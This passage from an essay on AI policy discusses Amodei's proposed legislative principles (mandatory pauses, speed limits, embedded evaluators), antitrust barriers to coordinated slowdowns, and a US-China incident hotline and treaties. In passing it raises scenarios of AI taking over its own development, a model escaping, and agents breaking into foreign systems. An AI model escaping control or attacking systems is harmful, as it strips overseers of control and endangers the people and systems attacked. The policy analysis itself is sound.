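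In November Amodei turned part of the plan into five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and would pace progress at the frontier. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reports that he wants the law to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models. If each generation took four months to build, adding the full pause would lengthen the cycle by about 50 percent at 60 days and about 75 percent at 90 days.

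A mandatory pause between generations would give every American developer time to improve its security against theft before a more valuable model existed, without losing ground to the others. But the current model would be just as exposed during the pause, and a foreign thief would have two or three more months in which it remained the best available. The pause would therefore have to come with a security requirement. A fixed pause would also end on schedule whatever the tests had found, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does.

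Speed limits are harder to write because the law would need a way to measure speed. METR's researchers had already disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, even with unredacted evidence. A legal limit would produce similar disputes with much more money at stake, so a regulator would need continuous access to the companies' internal data. Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide that access.

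A speed limit would help most against loss of control, because it would give people time to study each model before that model built the next one. It would also make it harder for one company to pull far ahead in secret, which Stix and colleagues feared could lead to internal misuse. It would not stop an executive from misusing a model that already complied with the limit.

Critics doubted that Anthropic wanted binding rules as much as these essays suggest. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's draft federal bill, which had leaked before the November essay. He judged it stronger in some ways than the bill it was based on and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government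 to block a dangerous model. In a long reply, Amodei offered evidence of Anthropic's good faith, including its support for California's law and its delay in releasing Mythos.

Calvin also cited Anthropic's remark after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will find it hard to wait without a guarantee that others will wait too, so the remark is consistent with wanting a law. But it also suggests that Anthropic would want any law to preserve its position.

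### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers then tend to get less and pay more. An agreement among AI companies to train fewer models or release them later looks similar, whatever the motive. A company may legally slow down alone, but the law discourages companies from slowing down together, which would hurt each of them less. Amodei called some of the coordination he wanted "legally challenging" for companies without government support.

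According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

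If the case rests only on public statements, it may be weak, because courts normally want evidence that competitors agreed on something. But even a weak case can make companies' lawyers nervous about joint meetings. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

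Companies can share information about hackers, adopt similar controls on insiders or admit the same evaluators without reducing what they sell, so these measures against theft and internal misuse carry less antitrust risk than a joint pause. Anthropic's commitments that depend on what competitors do involve no explicit agreement, because the company acts alone on what it observes, but a plaintiff might still describe them as an invitation to coordinate.

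A law requiring every company to pause would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. It would also bind a company that preferred to race, which no voluntary agreement can do.

### What the American and Chinese governments have done

The US government has so far responded to the companies' calls for a slowdown with the voluntary accord. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The definition would not itself restrict anyone, but a later law would need one to determine which models it covers.

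Amodei points to a hotline between the US and Chinese governments for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September 2026 during a Chinese state visit. It could be useful if a model escaped. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might break into systems in another country, whose government could easily mistake the intrusion for a foreign military operation. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help both sides find copies of the model. The hotline does much less about theft, since a government will not use it to report its own spies, and it does not commit either side to pause anything.

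The treaties would require far more from both governments. One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary compared the problem to climate negotiations, in which dominant countries resisted giving up an advantage or paying what they saw as more than their share. The United States has the leading companies, so it would give up more of a lead by stopping. China would have to accept inspections while behind, and might see the agreement as a way to keep it there.

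Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips. The controls make a stolen model less useful, because the thief has fewer chips to run it on and to train a successor with. But they also leave the United States with less to offer China in a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share in the benefits of AI the most promising incentives for joining one, and access to chips is probably among the things China would most want. The United States could offer chips safely only if inspectors could see what China did with them, so the two countries would have to agree on verification first.
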